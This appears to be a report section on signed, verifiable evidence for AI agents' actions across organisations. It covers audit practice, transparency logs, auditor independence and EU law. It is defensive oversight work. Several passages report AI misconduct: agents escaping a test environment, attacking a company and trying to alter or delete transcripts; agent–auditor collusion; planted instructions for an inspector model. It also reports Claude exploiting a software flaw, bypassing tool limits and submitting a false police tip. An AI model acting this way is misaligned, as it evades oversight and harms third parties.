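| Disclosure after a dispute | A verifier chosen in advance | The whole record of a disputed case, and nothing from other cases |

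In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a confidential inspector, a model that can search the private files but can reply to the outside party only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

Limiting the number of yes-or-no questions protects source code and long encryption keys, but it does little for patients. 32 questions are enough to pick out one of the 2.6 billion combinations of birth date and diagnosis code, so the hospital would also have to approve the questions.

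Rowstron tested the inspector on the code behind 21 published papers, not on agents' logs. An audit of five broad questions took between 20 and 85 minutes. When Rowstron gave the system the wrong paper for each set of code, it correctly answered that the code didn't match. But 18 of the 63 answers about code quality (29%) also changed, though they should have had little to do with the paper. Whether an agent misled a patient is at least as much a matter of judgement as code quality, so a single verdict would be weak evidence.

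The tests also used an emulated TEE and sent the files to an outside model, whose provider could see them. Running a smaller model inside the TEE avoids this but gives worse answers. The hospital could also plant instructions for the inspector in its own files. The signed transcript would preserve evidence of this, but someone would have to look for it.

A doctor or another expert reads the conversation on the hospital's computer in a secure room and takes away only a report. The expert can check the conversation against a witnessed checkpoint, so the hospital can't prepare a sanitised version. This is probably the best way to judge whether a patient was misled, but it is slow, and the expert will remember what the patient said.

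Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) developed the third arrangement in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. An agent's provider sets aside money to back specific promises, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list. The provider keeps the log, but its software sends the user a signed checkpoint after every record. If the user files a complaint, the provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. The provider loses the case if the log is missing or doesn't match the checkpoints, so losing evidence never helps it. The user must put down a deposit, which discourages complaints made only to get the log opened.

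Checking a log of 10,000 records took 0.3 seconds, but the log was often not enough to detect a violation. Across three sets of tests, the verifier detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of the others. When agents recorded permissions and similar facts in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.4%.

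The customer-service tests are the closest to a hospital agent talking to a patient. In those tests, the verifier caught only 18% of the runs with violations, or 60% when the records were structured. Language models decided which runs counted as violations, and people who checked a sample agreed with them in 27 of 30 cases. Hua and colleagues also leave out rules that need interpretation, so a person would still have to decide whether the agent misled the patient.

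Disclosure after a dispute is the best of these arrangements for the insurer's claim, because the insurer knows which record to ask for and the other patients' records stay closed. It works less well for the misled patient, who may never learn that the agent was wrong and so never complain. To find such cases, the hospital would have to let experts read a random sample of conversations in a secure room, including many in which nothing went wrong.

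## How signed evidence fits established audit practice

Companies relied on records they couldn't read long before they had AI agents. An audit trail is an ordered record that lets someone trace a transaction from end to end, such as from the hospital's claim back to the doctor who opened the file. An audit is an independent examination of such records, and often of the people and systems behind them, against stated criteria. In an assurance report, the auditor signs a conclusion that others can rely on. Federated verifiability supplies an audit trail across organisations, which someone still has to audit.

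### Reports on a supplier's controls

If the laboratory had 300 customers and each wanted to inspect its systems, it would face 300 inspections a year, and every inspector might see other customers' data. Instead, the laboratory can hire one auditor to inspect it once and write a report for all the customers. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report, which covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ISAE 3402 is an international standard for similar reports on controls that affect customers' financial accounts, such as a payroll company's controls.

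A SOC 2 audit of the laboratory might go like this:

1. The laboratory describes its system and its controls. One control might be that a supervisor must approve any change to a finished result.
2. The auditor judges whether the control would achieve its purpose if staff followed it.
3. The auditor tests whether staff did follow it, usually over six to twelve months. If they changed 400 results, the auditor might pick 25 and ask to see the approvals.
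4. The auditor lists any exceptions, such as one change without an approval, and signs an opinion.
5. Customers read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

This is a Type 2 report. A Type 1 report leaves out the third step and covers a single date.

The insurer can learn a lot about the laboratory this way without seeing any of its records. But the report can't settle whether the potassium result of 2 March is genuine. The auditor probably never looked at that result, and the period under audit may have ended in December. A receipt, by contrast, concerns the exact event in dispute, but the insurer can't tell from it whether supervisors review changes or whether the agent can bypass the wrapper.

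Signed evidence and conventional audits would therefore work well together. An auditor inside the laboratory could try to make the agent bypass the wrapper, find out who can use the signing key, and compare the number of blood samples delivered with the number of receipts. These checks would give the insurer some reason to trust the receipts. The auditor could also use signed receipts to check all 400 changes for approvals instead of 25.

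### Asking the other side

Financial auditors can check a company's bank balance through an external confirmation, in which the auditor writes to the bank and receives the reply directly. They can do the same with a customer who supposedly owes the company money. The auditor has to control the whole exchange, because a dishonest company could otherwise fake the reply.

Russell Wasendorf, who owned the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, deceived its auditors for years by giving them a post office box as the bank's address. He collected their confirmation letters, filled in the balance he needed and forged a bank officer's signature. The firm collapsed in 2012, after its regulator moved to electronic confirmations, with about $200 million of customers' money missing. An insurer that accepts a hospital's public key from a laboratory makes the same mistake as those auditors, because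 the laboratory could supply its own key instead.

An acknowledgement serves much the same purpose as a confirmation. Its advantages are that the hospital signs before anyone knows there will be a dispute, and that it can cover every message instead of the few an auditor selects. However, no independent person asks the question or follows up on odd answers.

Signed acknowledgements have limits that auditors already know from confirmation requests. A customer may confirm a debt but be unable to pay it, and a hospital may acknowledge a result that is wrong. If a bank doesn't reply to a request, the auditor looks for other evidence. PeerReview similarly treats silence as grounds for suspicion, not as proof. Neither confirmation requests nor signed acknowledgements work if the two sides collude.

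### Public logs of web certificates

Certificate Transparency is the largest working example of the cryptography behind federated verifiability. A web browser checks a certificate to decide whether it has reached the real google.com. In the certificate, a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Its signature was valid, and Google had no list where it could have found the certificate.

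Google engineers began work on a remedy the same year, and the IETF published it in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these promises in the final certificate.
4. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without enough promises.
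5. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their own names.

In 2015, Google discovered from Certificate Transparency logs that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. The regular outside audits that certificate authorities must pass had not found them.

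Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers otherwise reject them, and the insurer could likewise refuse to pay claims that lack evidence. It should also ask for inclusion proofs, since a log operator can break a promise to add a record. It should expect adoption to be slow, since Chrome extended the logging requirement to all new certificates only in 2018, and Firefox introduced it on desktop computers in 2025. Laurie and colleagues published Version 2.0 of the standard in 2021, but the industry has not adopted it.

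### Signed statements for supply chains

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from certificates to any signed statement about a product. The IETF published the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as a proposed standard in June 2026, so it has much firmer standing than individual drafts like Acta.

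In SCITT's main use, a software company signs a statement about its product, such as a list of components or the result of a security scan, and sends it to the operator of a log. The operator checks the signature, applies a published registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a "receipt". A SCITT receipt is the log's signed proof that it contains the statement, so it resembles an inclusion proof with a checkpoint, whereas a receipt in federated verifiability records what an agent did.

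Two of SCITT's rules would help with problems in the hospital's case. A2A-CaseVerify leaves the rules for checking a case out of the root, so a reviewer can change them later, whereas a SCITT operator must record its registration policy in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. SCITT's other rule is that issuers register a new statement under the same subject when they learn that a product's condition has changed. If the laboratory did this for the spoiled potassium sample, the insurer could look up the subject and find the withdrawal.

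But SCITT can't make the laboratory register the withdrawal. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, or register some and withhold others. They advise users to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. Because the laboratory needs the insurer to accept its results, it has to register them, but it can still leave out a withdrawal that it would rather nobody saw.

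An individual draft submitted to the IETF, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts SCITT to AI agents. The agent's operator signs each record, and an independent custodian runs the log and checks the sequence for gaps.

### How the practices compare

| Practice | Who signs | What someone checks | All events or a sample | Who can see it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISAE 3402 report | The auditor | Whether controls suit their purpose and, in Type 2, whether staff follow them | Usually a sample | Customers, in confidence | The auditor lists exceptions and may qualify the opinion |
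| External confirmation | The bank or other counterparty | A balance or transaction | Items the auditor selects | The auditor | The auditor investigates or seeks other evidence |
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities and log operators | Whether the logs promised to include a certificate and its domain's owner requested it | All certificates that enforcing browsers accept | Everyone | Browsers reject the certificate, or the authority revokes it and may lose browsers' trust |
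| SCITT | The issuer and the log operator | The signature and the registration policy | Every statement the issuer submits | Anyone with access to the log | The operator refuses the statement, or users reject it |
| Federated verifiability | Deployers, their counterparties and witnesses | Whether the evidence supports a claim under agreed rules | All recorded events, or those behind one claim | The organisations involved, mostly as hashes | The verifier rejects the claim, and the contract or a court settles who pays |

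Certificate Transparency looks most similar to federated verifiability, but it works on public data. Google recognised the false certificate because it could read the certificate and knew which ones it had ordered. If the laboratory published a log of salted hashes, nobody could spot an invented potassium result from the log alone. The laboratory can't make the log readable without publishing its patients' results. Even certificate logs reveal more than some companies would like, because they make the names of internal servers searchable.

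Assurance reports also differ because they contain human judgement. An auditor who finds one unapproved change among 25 has to decide how much it matters. The change may have corrected a typing error or altered a diagnosis, and a verifier would report the same missing approval in both cases. The auditor also stakes a professional reputation, and sometimes a licence, on the opinion.

The word "attestation" can obscure this difference. Birkholz and colleagues quote two definitions. In trusted computing, it means that a machine signs measurements stored in its hardware and someone checks them. The standards body ISO defines it as a statement, "based on a decision", that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. A receipt from the laboratory's gateway is signed but involves no such decision.

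### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor's judgement is worth little if the audited company controls it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors of AI agents need more than a yes or no on independence. They grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's technology shares with the agent's | How far the evidence resists tampering |
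|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent wrote it |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The agent can't alter it, but the company or its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody can alter it unnoticed once outside witnesses have countersigned the log |
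| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No AI components, or the auditor uses fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Protected hardware also guards against invented records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The middle axis is there because auditors now use AI agents themselves, and a trick that works on one model often works on another from the same family.

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an agent that misses 100 faults and an internal audit team that checks its work with a second agent from the same model family. They assume that the second agent has the same blind spot for 90 of the faults. It catches 9.9 of the other ten on average. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so about 5.9 of the 100 faults get reported.

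More AI auditors don't necessarily help. If the errors of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, the auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. If the same correlation applied to the five models that judged Nguyen and Husain's attacks on Agent Trust Infrastructure, they would have been worth about 1.8 votes.

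Nobody has tested the protocol on real agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what their own model implies for four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. These are the chances of finding and reporting whichever kind an audit handles worst:

| Audit | Grades on the three axes | Overall grade | Worst case |
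|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, evidence from protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, otherwise as above | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that the exact percentages come from assumptions. With other plausible values for two of them, the 5.9% in the earlier example could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros depend less on these assumptions because they follow from the premise that an auditor can't find a rewritten log entry if the evidence doesn't show that anyone rewrote it. The table also gives a good reason to publish all three grades, since two audits with the same overall grade differ by more than 50 points.

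The only outside application so far is by Joel Hillier, who also wrote a checker for AIREP. He graded his own company's verification service 2 for control and 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a company that grades itself has no independence on the first axis, so they treat this as a worked example.

### An auditor who sees only receipts

Suppose the insurer appoints and pays an auditor to examine the laboratory's agent. The auditor receives 1,200 receipts, all signed by the laboratory's gateway, and checks them with a simple program.

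On the first axis the auditor scores 3, provided the contract gives it enforceable access. This score reflects only independence from the laboratory, and the insurer has its own interest in the outcome. The second axis is harder to score, but a 1, for shared tools, seems about right. The program contains no AI, but Ghanem and Al-Bander grade such a program by whether it gets its data independently, and here all the data comes through the laboratory's gateway. If the gateway cuts off long answers, the auditor's copy will be cut off too.

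The receipts score only 1 for evidence if the laboratory alone holds the log, and 2 if the log's checkpoints are witnessed. Neither grade rules out an invented result, which is what the insurer would suspect first. When Ghanem and Al-Bander count invented records as a fifth kind of fault, the worst case falls to zero for every audit with evidence below grade 3. Even grade 3 would not be enough here, because the laboratory could feed its protected gateway false data from its own database.

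An acknowledgement from the hospital would give the auditor a source of data that the laboratory doesn't control. This would help more than the grades reflect, because without protected hardware the evidence still scores no more than 2. The scale was designed around tampering by the agent, its operator and its provider, and has no level for a record that a counterparty also signed. Financial auditors would probably consider that a serious omission.

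No evidence grade shows whether the receipts are complete. Hillier's service records the hashes of public web pages, and 74 of its readings stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so their hashes were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out and why. Without such a statement from the laboratory, the auditor can conclude only that these 1,200 receipts are intact. The statement is itself another claim for the auditor to check.

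### Choosing which events to preserve

An auditor also needs to know what each receipt is evidence for. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes an external recorder for agents and links the events it preserves to control objectives, the goals that a company's controls are meant to achieve. Brömme was responding to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the investigation Brömme cites, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. There were also reported attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts, so a company can't rely on logs that its agents can change.

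The first three columns below follow Brömme's mapping, and the last applies it to the hospital:

| Control objective | Event to preserve | Evidence | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A request for approval and the decision | Hash of both | A doctor approves the blood test |
| Policy conformance | A required step | Identifier of the policy or control, and the event's hash | The agent checks the patient's insurance cover |
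| Tool control | An action outside the system | Commitments to the parameters and the result | The agent files the claim |
| Segregation of duties | A review before an action | Ordered proofs of the handover | One agent reviews the claim before another sends it |
| Incident analysis | Suspicious activity | A tamper-evident timeline | Someone tries to edit a signed order |

With these records, an auditor could check whether the doctor approved the test before the agent ordered it, and whether the agent ordered the test that the doctor approved. A SOC 2 auditor does something similar when testing a control. But Brömme warns that a company can faithfully document a badly designed control.

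The hospital would keep routine messages in-house and anchor them in periodic batches, as Brömme suggests. Events with serious consequences, such as human approvals, outside tool calls, changes to access rights, data transfers and policy exceptions, may need to be anchored immediately or individually. This costs less and exposes less information than anchoring every event separately, but it gives some power to whoever classifies the events. If the laboratory classed the withdrawal of a result as routine, it could alter or delete the record before the next batch was anchored. The organisations should therefore agree on the list of serious events together, and the laboratory's customers should insist that it include withdrawals.

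Brömme also suggests anchoring the results of regular checks of the evidence. A monitoring program could confirm each night that the stored records still match their hashes and that no expected event is missing, as long as an independent source defines which events to expect. The auditor would then have evidence that the checks ran all year, whereas a sample would cover only a few dates. The proposal is an early draft, and Brömme has not tested it.

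### What current standards ask of agent logs

Existing standards for AI systems mostly require companies to keep logs but let them choose the format. *AIVS* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, notes that the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logging but defines no data structure. A draft requirement from HITRUST, whose security framework is common in American healthcare, is more specific and calls for the model's exact input and output, the time, the user and the model version. A hospital could not meet this requirement with hashes alone, so it would have to keep raw logs even if it shared only receipts.

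AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents, developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC explains the certification process in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors assess a company's controls, AIUC runs technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue a certificate. AIUC states that it has a commercial interest in this kind of assurance.

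The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has separate controls for logging activity, logging what agents execute, storing logs and protecting their integrity, and another for records of tool calls. AIUC recommends relying on records of inputs, outputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, and treating a model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. This advice suits federated verifiability, whose receipts cover actions but not reasoning.

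Tamper-evidence is a weaker point. myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity* reproduces a version of the requirement that numbers the controls differently from the July release. In that version, logging and storage are core controls, but making logs tamper-evident, so that gaps and reordering show up, is supplemental. The typical proof is a screenshot or a document showing, for example, that the storage system doesn't allow changes. An auditor can reasonably accept that after looking around the laboratory, but the insurer can't check a screenshot against a disputed result.

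AIUC itself distinguishes certification, which indicates that a company meets set criteria, from assurance about whether the controls suit a particular use and work in practice. If the laboratory has an AIUC-1 certificate, the insurer should still ask whether the audit covered both the agent that handles its tests and the integrity of the logs.

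## Legal duties, shared rules and reasons to take part

Unlike SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates, which are voluntary, legal duties are mandatory. The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed legal rules on what AI systems must record. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer.

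### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | None |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents | Six months |

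The Act mostly leaves providers to decide which events to record. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act sets a fixed list only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. That list includes the time of each use and the people who checked the results.

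*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply with the Act, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The hospital's log might show that a doctor clicked "approve", but not whether the doctor understood that the agent was waiting for a medical judgement. This is the researchers' interpretation of the law, which does not bind courts.

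None of the three articles applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An annotated text of *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

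Even then, the Act might not cover the hospital's dispute. An agent that only sends orders and files claims is probably not high-risk. An agent that chooses tests might be, if its software counts as a medical device. A system that a public authority uses to decide who is entitled to healthcare benefits is also high-risk.

The logs are mainly accessible to public authorities. Under Article 21, a provider must give authorities access to the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with them. Some people affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the deployer for an explanation, but not for the log.

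Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require anyone to sign a log or share it with a business partner. The closest duty is in Article 25, which requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This helps a company that builds a system from other companies' parts, but it does not give the insurer a right to see the laboratory's records.

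The retention period may also be too short. If the insurer contests the 2 March test in October, the laboratory might already have lawfully deleted its log. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, but the insurer would be safer if its contract specified a date until which the laboratory must keep the log.

### Signed records in court

In the EU, the eIDAS regulation governs electronic signatures and their equivalent for organisations, electronic seals. Under Article 35, a court can't reject a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic. If the seal is "qualified", the court must also presume that the sealed data is intact and came from the named organisation, unless someone proves otherwise.

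The laboratory's receipts would not get this presumption, because a qualified seal requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider. If the laboratory certified its own keys, the insurer would have to show that they belonged to the laboratory. The laboratory could put a qualified seal on each checkpoint instead of on every receipt. The presumption would then cover the checkpoint, and the insurer could link a particular receipt to it with an inclusion proof. An expert might have to explain the proof to the judge.

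In the United States, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data is authentic, usually by comparing hashes. The person doesn't normally have to testify. The certificate shows that the copy matches the original, but the other side can still argue that the original is false.

American courts also restrict hearsay, which means statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. If a court treats a receipt as the laboratory's statement, the insurer can use it against the laboratory, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them. But the laboratory would need an exception, such as the one for regular business records, to use the same receipt in its own favour.

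### Three tiers of governance

Since the law does not make the organisations exchange evidence, they need rules of their own. Reid and colleagues, who work at Australia's Gradient Institute, sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Common governance | Basis of trust | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The hospital's ordering agent passes work to its billing agent |
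| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | The shared framework | The hospital, the laboratory and the insurer have a contract |
| Open | No central authority | Each side checks the other or doesn't trust it | An unknown laboratory's agent contacts the hospital |

An organisation can change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as a customer sends one. The insurer might think that only patients use its website when some of the users are agents.

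The "broken attribution chain" is a problem of the second tier. Good record-keeping may be enough to find the cause of a failure inside one organisation, but when several are involved, even joining all their records may not be enough. Some failures come from how agents interact and have no single faulty step.

Reid and colleagues recommend a federated audit infrastructure that closely matches the keys, receipts and witnessed checkpoints of federated verifiability. They acknowledge the same limit, which is that a signature shows that the signer committed to a record, not that the recorded action happened.

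Their analysis leaves out failures in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. That limit is reasonable for a report on agents, but it excludes most of what the insurer suspects. If a laboratory invents a result, its identity, signatures and log look the same as an honest laboratory's.

Some of their advice for agents within a single organisation would also help between organisations. They recommend passing work in fixed fields instead of free text, and logging what the receiving agent inferred as well as what it received. Suppose the hospital's agent writes "repeat the usual blood tests", and the laboratory's agent takes this to mean potassium and glucose. Both sides' hashes of the message match, so the receipts don't show why the laboratory tested for glucose. A record of the inference would show this, but it would also reveal more to the hospital about how the laboratory's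 agent works.

### Why a company might stay out

Signed evidence helps a company when the company is right and binds it when it is wrong. Each premise of the argument for federated verifiability therefore asks the laboratory to give up some room for manoeuvre:

| What the laboratory has to provide | How this helps it | How this can hurt it | How it might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts for what its agent did | It can show that it committed to a result early | It can't quietly correct an error | Sign only that an action was permitted |
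| Responsibility for its keys | Partners can't blame it for someone else's agent | It answers for whatever a thief signs | Disclaim responsibility in the contract |
| References to earlier records | It can show that the hospital ordered the test | The insurer can see that a claim rests on a withdrawn result | Agree only to a short list of checks |
| Complete records | It can answer a charge of hiding something | Each withdrawal may cost it a payment | Class awkward events as routine, or don't log them |
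| Enough detail for an audit | It can settle a dispute without opening its log | Partners learn about its business and its errors | Hide more fields than privacy requires |

Recording less is also safer than destroying records. American courts can penalise a company that loses electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they generally don't require companies to create that evidence.

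But honest companies have a reason to join, which puts pressure on the others. Suppose four laboratories each have 100 contested claims a year, worth $40 apiece. If a laboratory provides signed evidence, the insurer pays it for exactly the claims that are right. The insurer can't tell which of the other laboratories' claims are right, so it pays them based on the average share of claims that are right. Taking part costs a laboratory $500 a year.

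| Laboratory | Share of contested claims that are right | Income with evidence, after the $500 | Income without evidence when it decides | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $3,100 | $2,400 | Yes |
| B | 70% | $2,300 | $2,000 | Yes, after A |
| C | 50% | $1,500 | $1,600 | No |
| D | 30% | $700 | $1,600 | No |

At first, the average share is 60%, so staying out is worth $2,400 and only A gains by joining. Once A joins, the average among the other three falls to 50%, and B also does better by joining. The average for C and D is then 40%, and the $500 is just enough to keep C out.

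The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if disclosure costs nothing and nobody can lie, this process, called unravelling, continues until nearly everyone discloses. Neither condition holds here. A lower cost would bring C in, but a dishonest laboratory could also join and sign receipts for invented results. The insurer should therefore treat refusal to take part as a bad sign, without treating participation as proof of honesty.

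### Who could make them join

A marketplace where agents buy and sell services could admit only companies that exchange signed receipts. It could also decide in advance who bears the loss when evidence is missing. American card networks introduced a similar rule in October 2015. When a criminal used a counterfeit chip card in a shop, the loss generally fell on the shop if its terminal could not read chips. In the marketplace, a laboratory that should have an acknowledgement but can't produce it would lose the dispute. This would sometimes be unfair to a company that lost a record by accident, but it would discourage companies from losing records on purpose.

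Finding someone with enough power to impose the rule is difficult. Browser makers were able to demand logged certificates because every website needs browsers. A large insurer has similar power over laboratories because it can refuse to pay without evidence. But it could also write rules that bind everyone except itself, so laboratories should insist that it acknowledge the claims and results it receives.

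Procurement terms are easier to arrange. When the hospital buys testing services, its contract can require receipts for completed tests, a record of every withdrawal and a retention period longer than six months. It can also state who is responsible if a key is stolen. This works well with direct partners. But if the laboratory sends samples to a second laboratory, the hospital has no contract with the second one, so it needs to require the first to pass the terms on.

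Liability insurers could charge less for agents that leave signed evidence. Hua and colleagues' design gives providers a stronger reason to keep it, because a provider that can't produce a matching log loses the case. But a policyholder can also lose its cover if evidence shows that it misdescribed its controls. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy, arguing that the company had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel it. A company that promised complete agent logs would run the same risk if a dispute revealed a gap. Insurers can also refuse to cover harm from generative AI, and standard American policy wording for that exclusion has been available since January 2026.

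Regulation applies even to companies that customers cannot pressure. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a company can meet these duties by keeping an unsigned log, without showing it to any partner.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more useful pressure on companies to keep good records. It covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive doesn't help the insurer, who is only deciding whether to pay $40 for a test, because it protects people harmed by defective products.

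Payment terms are probably the best tool for the insurer's dispute. The insurer already decides whether to pay, and the contract can set the same conditions for every claim without a new law.

### Competing formats and an early product

Organisations that want to exchange evidence still have to choose a format. Acta mainly records access decisions. PEAC lets a service publish its terms for automated visitors and send those visitors signed receipts. OVERT is a proposed standard for evidence about AI systems while they run. AIREP and the adaptation of SCITT to AI agents are other options.

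If the hospital converts an Acta receipt into another format, the laboratory's signature no longer verifies, because it covers the exact original bytes. The hospital could sign the converted version itself, but then the insurer would have only the hospital's word for what the laboratory signed. The insurer therefore needs the original and a program that can read it. With five formats in use, it needs five programs. Two programs for the same format can also disagree, as Ghosh's did.

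Converting a record to another format can also change its meaning. If a program turned Acta's "allow" into another format's "completed", a receipt showing permission to run a test would be treated as evidence that the test took place. Before accepting several formats, the organisations should agree which record types support which claims, and treat a record as missing if its type has no equivalent.

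Gillin (2026), in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*, describes a product close to federated verifiability. The American company Action State launched it in October 2026, with three parts:

- EvidenceBook keeps each organisation's own signed history. A buyer records what it requested and paid, and the seller records what it accepted and reported delivering. They can then compare selected records to find conflicts and gaps.
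- Terms Packs check the records against business or legal rules and report each requirement as met, missed or impossible to evaluate. The first pack covers duties under the EU AI Act.
- Countersign is an outside service that checks an evidence bundle's structure and cryptography, signs its findings and puts them in a public log.

The records use another open format, Agent Action Capsules. Checking them is free and works offline, and a company can use EvidenceBook even if its partner doesn't. This makes it easier to start, but a history kept by the laboratory alone is only the laboratory's account. EvidenceBook's free public witness shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain time. If the witness checks nothing else, the laboratory could have two conflicting checkpoints witnessed.

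Gillin's account is inconsistent about how much EvidenceBook proves. It cites Steven Mih, Action State's chief executive, as saying that a preserved record may be inaccurate or incomplete, but then states that EvidenceBook verifies that reported events occurred. Mih's statement is more reliable, because signatures and checkpoints can't show that an event took place. Countersign does not certify outcomes or completeness either. The insurer could use these tools to find that the hospital's and the laboratory's records disagree, but not to tell whether both are false.

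### A false tip to the police

Everyone in the hospital's case has a contract with someone else in it, but AI agents also affect people who have no such contract. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

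One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip as though it came from someone who might know about a killing. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

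The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Neither organisation had noticed the tip for the first 72 days, and Anthropic knew about it for the remaining nine before telling the police.

Anthropic had the transcript of its test throughout, and the police had the tip. The contact fields were blank, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so the police could not tell from the form whom to ask. If the agent had attached a receipt signed with a recognised Anthropic key, the police could have hashed the tip, matched it to the receipt and contacted the company the next day.

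Shared evidence could therefore have shortened the first 72 days, but only if a person or program at the police department had checked for the signature. The police also couldn't have rejected unsigned tips, because human witnesses may want to stay anonymous. The protection would depend on Anthropic making every agent sign, including agents in tests that it doesn't expect to affect anyone.

Evidence sent from the website to Anthropic might have worked better. If the police website had sent an acknowledgement to an address that Anthropic monitored, the company would have received it that night. A receipt in Anthropic's own log could also have alerted the company if it named the website in readable form. Anthropic wouldn't have needed to share that receipt, only to check its log for destinations where a false statement could do harm.

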